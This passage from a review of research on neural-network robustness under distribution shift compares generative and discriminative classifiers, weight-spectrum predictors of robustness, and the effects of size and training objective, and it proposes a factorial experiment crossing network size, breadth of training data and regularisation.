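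Feuer and colleagues also compared a ResNet-26, a ResNet-50 and a version of ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold. More parameters usually improved robustness, but could reduce it with 120,000 images or fewer. Together with Djolonga and colleagues' result, this suggests that large networks lose their advantage, or even do worse, when data are scarce. Feuer and colleagues found that replacing class labels with captions didn't improve robustness, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding for CLIP.

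### The training objective as another cause

Two networks can have the same architecture, size and training images but different training objectives. Dünkel and colleagues compared versions of one vision transformer on images they generated with snow, fog and changes of style. Standard supervised training on ImageNet gave a relative corruption error of 0.926. Pretraining on the same images without labels, then fine-tuning, lowered this to between 0.636 and 0.732, depending on the method. Supervised pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K gave 0.722, so changing the objective helped about as much as adding data, or more. However, a supervised transformer of the same size with a modern training recipe scored 0.610, so training details other than the objective also matter a great deal.

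Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed the objective more radically. The usual classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the image given a label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

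The image classifier is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a bird, the model removes added noise from its photograph once given the label "waterbird" and once given the label "landbird". The label that gives the smaller error is the prediction. For text, a language model computes how probable the whole comment is after a "toxic" token and after a "not toxic" one.

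A discriminative network can classify most Waterbirds images from the background alone, but a generative model has to model the bird as well as the background. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of both kinds of classifier, all trained from scratch. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, and FMoW contains satellite images. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst group, on slides from a new hospital for Camelyon17, or on the worst region at a later time for FMoW.

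| Dataset | Ordinary, discriminative | Ordinary, generative | Shifted, discriminative | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifts, though the margin depends on the comparison. On CelebA, a discriminative network trained with balanced classes reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were more accurate overall but had no extra effective robustness, because the same line related in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy for both kinds of classifier.

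Size is an alternative explanation, because the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has only 26 million. To test this, Li and colleagues trained discriminative networks up to ResNet-152 on Waterbirds, with various learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The larger networks did no better. The largest had only about 60 million parameters, but a test on CivilComments kept the architecture and number of parameters the same. Changing only the training objective raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. Training the network to model the text without regard to the label, in addition to classifying it, made no difference.

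They also measured how strongly individual comments still affected the weight updates during training. In the discriminative model, this effect soon vanished for comments that fitted the spurious correlation and later faded for comments that did not. In the generative model, it stayed similar for both groups and grew slightly.

The advantage depends on how reliable the core feature is, which a simple version of their artificial data makes clear. Let the core feature be the label, $\pm1$, plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the spurious feature equal the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method, gives each independent feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the weights are

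$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2},\qquad w_{\text{spurious}}=\frac{1.6}{0.36}\approx4.4.$$

For $\sigma=0.15$, the core weight is about 89, and the classifier makes almost no errors, even on examples where the spurious feature is wrong. For $\sigma=0.6$, the core weight is only 5.6, and the classifier gets 37% of those examples wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments with limited data, the generative method did much better than logistic regression on such examples at $\sigma=0.15$ and consistently worse at $\sigma=0.6$. They conclude that neither kind of classifier is always better.

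Dünkel and colleagues found a case where a generative classifier did worse. When images were altered with snow or a cartoon style, a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average, compared with 7 for a supervised transformer and 5 for one pretrained without labels. Snow adds content to an image and covers parts of it, so it may reduce accuracy more in a model that has to represent the whole image. The evidence in favour of generative classifiers therefore applies mainly to spurious features.

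None of the three factors explains the CivilComments result well, since the data and the number of parameters stayed the same. The generative objective could be called a form of regularisation because it favours different solutions, but it isn't just a stronger penalty. Varying weight decay on Waterbirds didn't eliminate the difference.

### Correlations that reverse between groups of models

Researchers have also looked for a single property that predicts robustness across many models. Architecture can confound this search, so the *RobustART* benchmark (2021) compares different architectures with the same training, and different training methods on the same architecture. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Many correlations from earlier work disappeared. Models with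 a stronger preference for shape tended to be less accurate on ordinary images, and adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. None of the preferences studied, whether for shape, texture or a range of frequencies, predicted all kinds of generalisation.

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to predict robustness from the weights alone, without any test data. One of their statistics is the stable rank of a layer's weight matrix $W$,

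$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2},$$

which compares the total strength of the layer with its strength in the single strongest direction. A layer that stretches ten directions equally and ignores the rest has a stable rank of 10. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

One study measured how much accuracy 116 models for images, text, proteins and other data lost under a distribution shift. No single statistic predicted this loss well across all the models, and the best had a correlation of only 0.245. With the best statistic for each group of models, the average strength of the correlation was 0.478 when the models were grouped by pretraining method, 0.745 by architecture and 0.824 by both. The direction of the correlation also differed between groups. A higher average stable rank went with a larger loss of accuracy among ten language models of the BERT type (0.808), but with a smaller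 loss among 11 protein models with the same kind of architecture and pretraining (−0.891).

The rise to 0.824 is partly an effect of small groups. Most of the 15 groups contain between five and eight models, and a random ordering of five models gives a rank correlation with an average absolute value of 0.42. Choosing the best of several statistics raises the correlation further. To address this, Bae and colleagues recorded their predictions before testing further families of models for brain signals, genomes and proteins, and they predicted the direction correctly each time.

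The number of parameters alone gave an average correlation of 0.686, and in six of the 15 groups it did at least as well as the chosen statistic. In those groups, the statistic may only reflect size. An intervention on the models' internal features gives more direct evidence, since it narrowed the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data by 24%. But the models kept only 87.5% of their ordinary performance, and this loss may account for part of the narrowing.

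### The missing experiment

Researchers have directly tested how network size interacts with the amount of data and the length of training, and how augmentation interacts with the amount of data. Sagawa and colleagues tested how size interacts with the make-up of the groups under a reweighted loss. In none of these studies did researchers test how network size, breadth of data and regularisation all interact.

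Such an experiment would need at least eight kinds of network, one for each combination of small or large size, narrow or broad training data, and weak or strong penalty. Both training sets should contain the same number of images of the same objects. The narrow set might contain only sharp daylight photographs, while the broad set might mix lighting, weather, cameras and styles. Augmentation should be the same for all the networks, because it changes the data as well as regularising them.

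Ordinary accuracy is hard to hold fixed without changing one of the causes being tested. Stopping the better networks early would equalise accuracy but also regularise them, and giving them fewer images would make them more over-parameterised. A better approach is to train each kind of network on several amounts of data, plot accuracy on distorted images against ordinary accuracy, and compare the curves where ordinary accuracy is equal. With three amounts of data and five random seeds, this would take 120 networks, far fewer than the 85,000 that Wiles and colleagues trained, although many of theirs were small.

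The test distortions must be absent from both training sets. LAION-C is a good starting point because its distortions are rare even on the web. It has 273 images per class for each distortion and strength, which its designers say is enough to make a 3% difference between models statistically significant. Some of these distortions may still appear in the training sets, so the experimenters should also search both sets and remove images with mosaics, stickers and similar effects. To test ordinary blur and noise as well, they would have to filter the broad set just as carefully.

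If each factor is harmful by itself, large networks with narrow data and a weak penalty should do worst, and changing any one of the three should help. If spare parameters do harm only by letting a network memorise exceptions, extra size should lower accuracy only when the data are narrow and the penalty is weak. It may also be that, among networks with equal ordinary accuracy, only the breadth of the training data matters, as in the invented road-sign example. The results on generative classifiers justify adding the training objective as a fourth factor, which would double the number of networks to 240.
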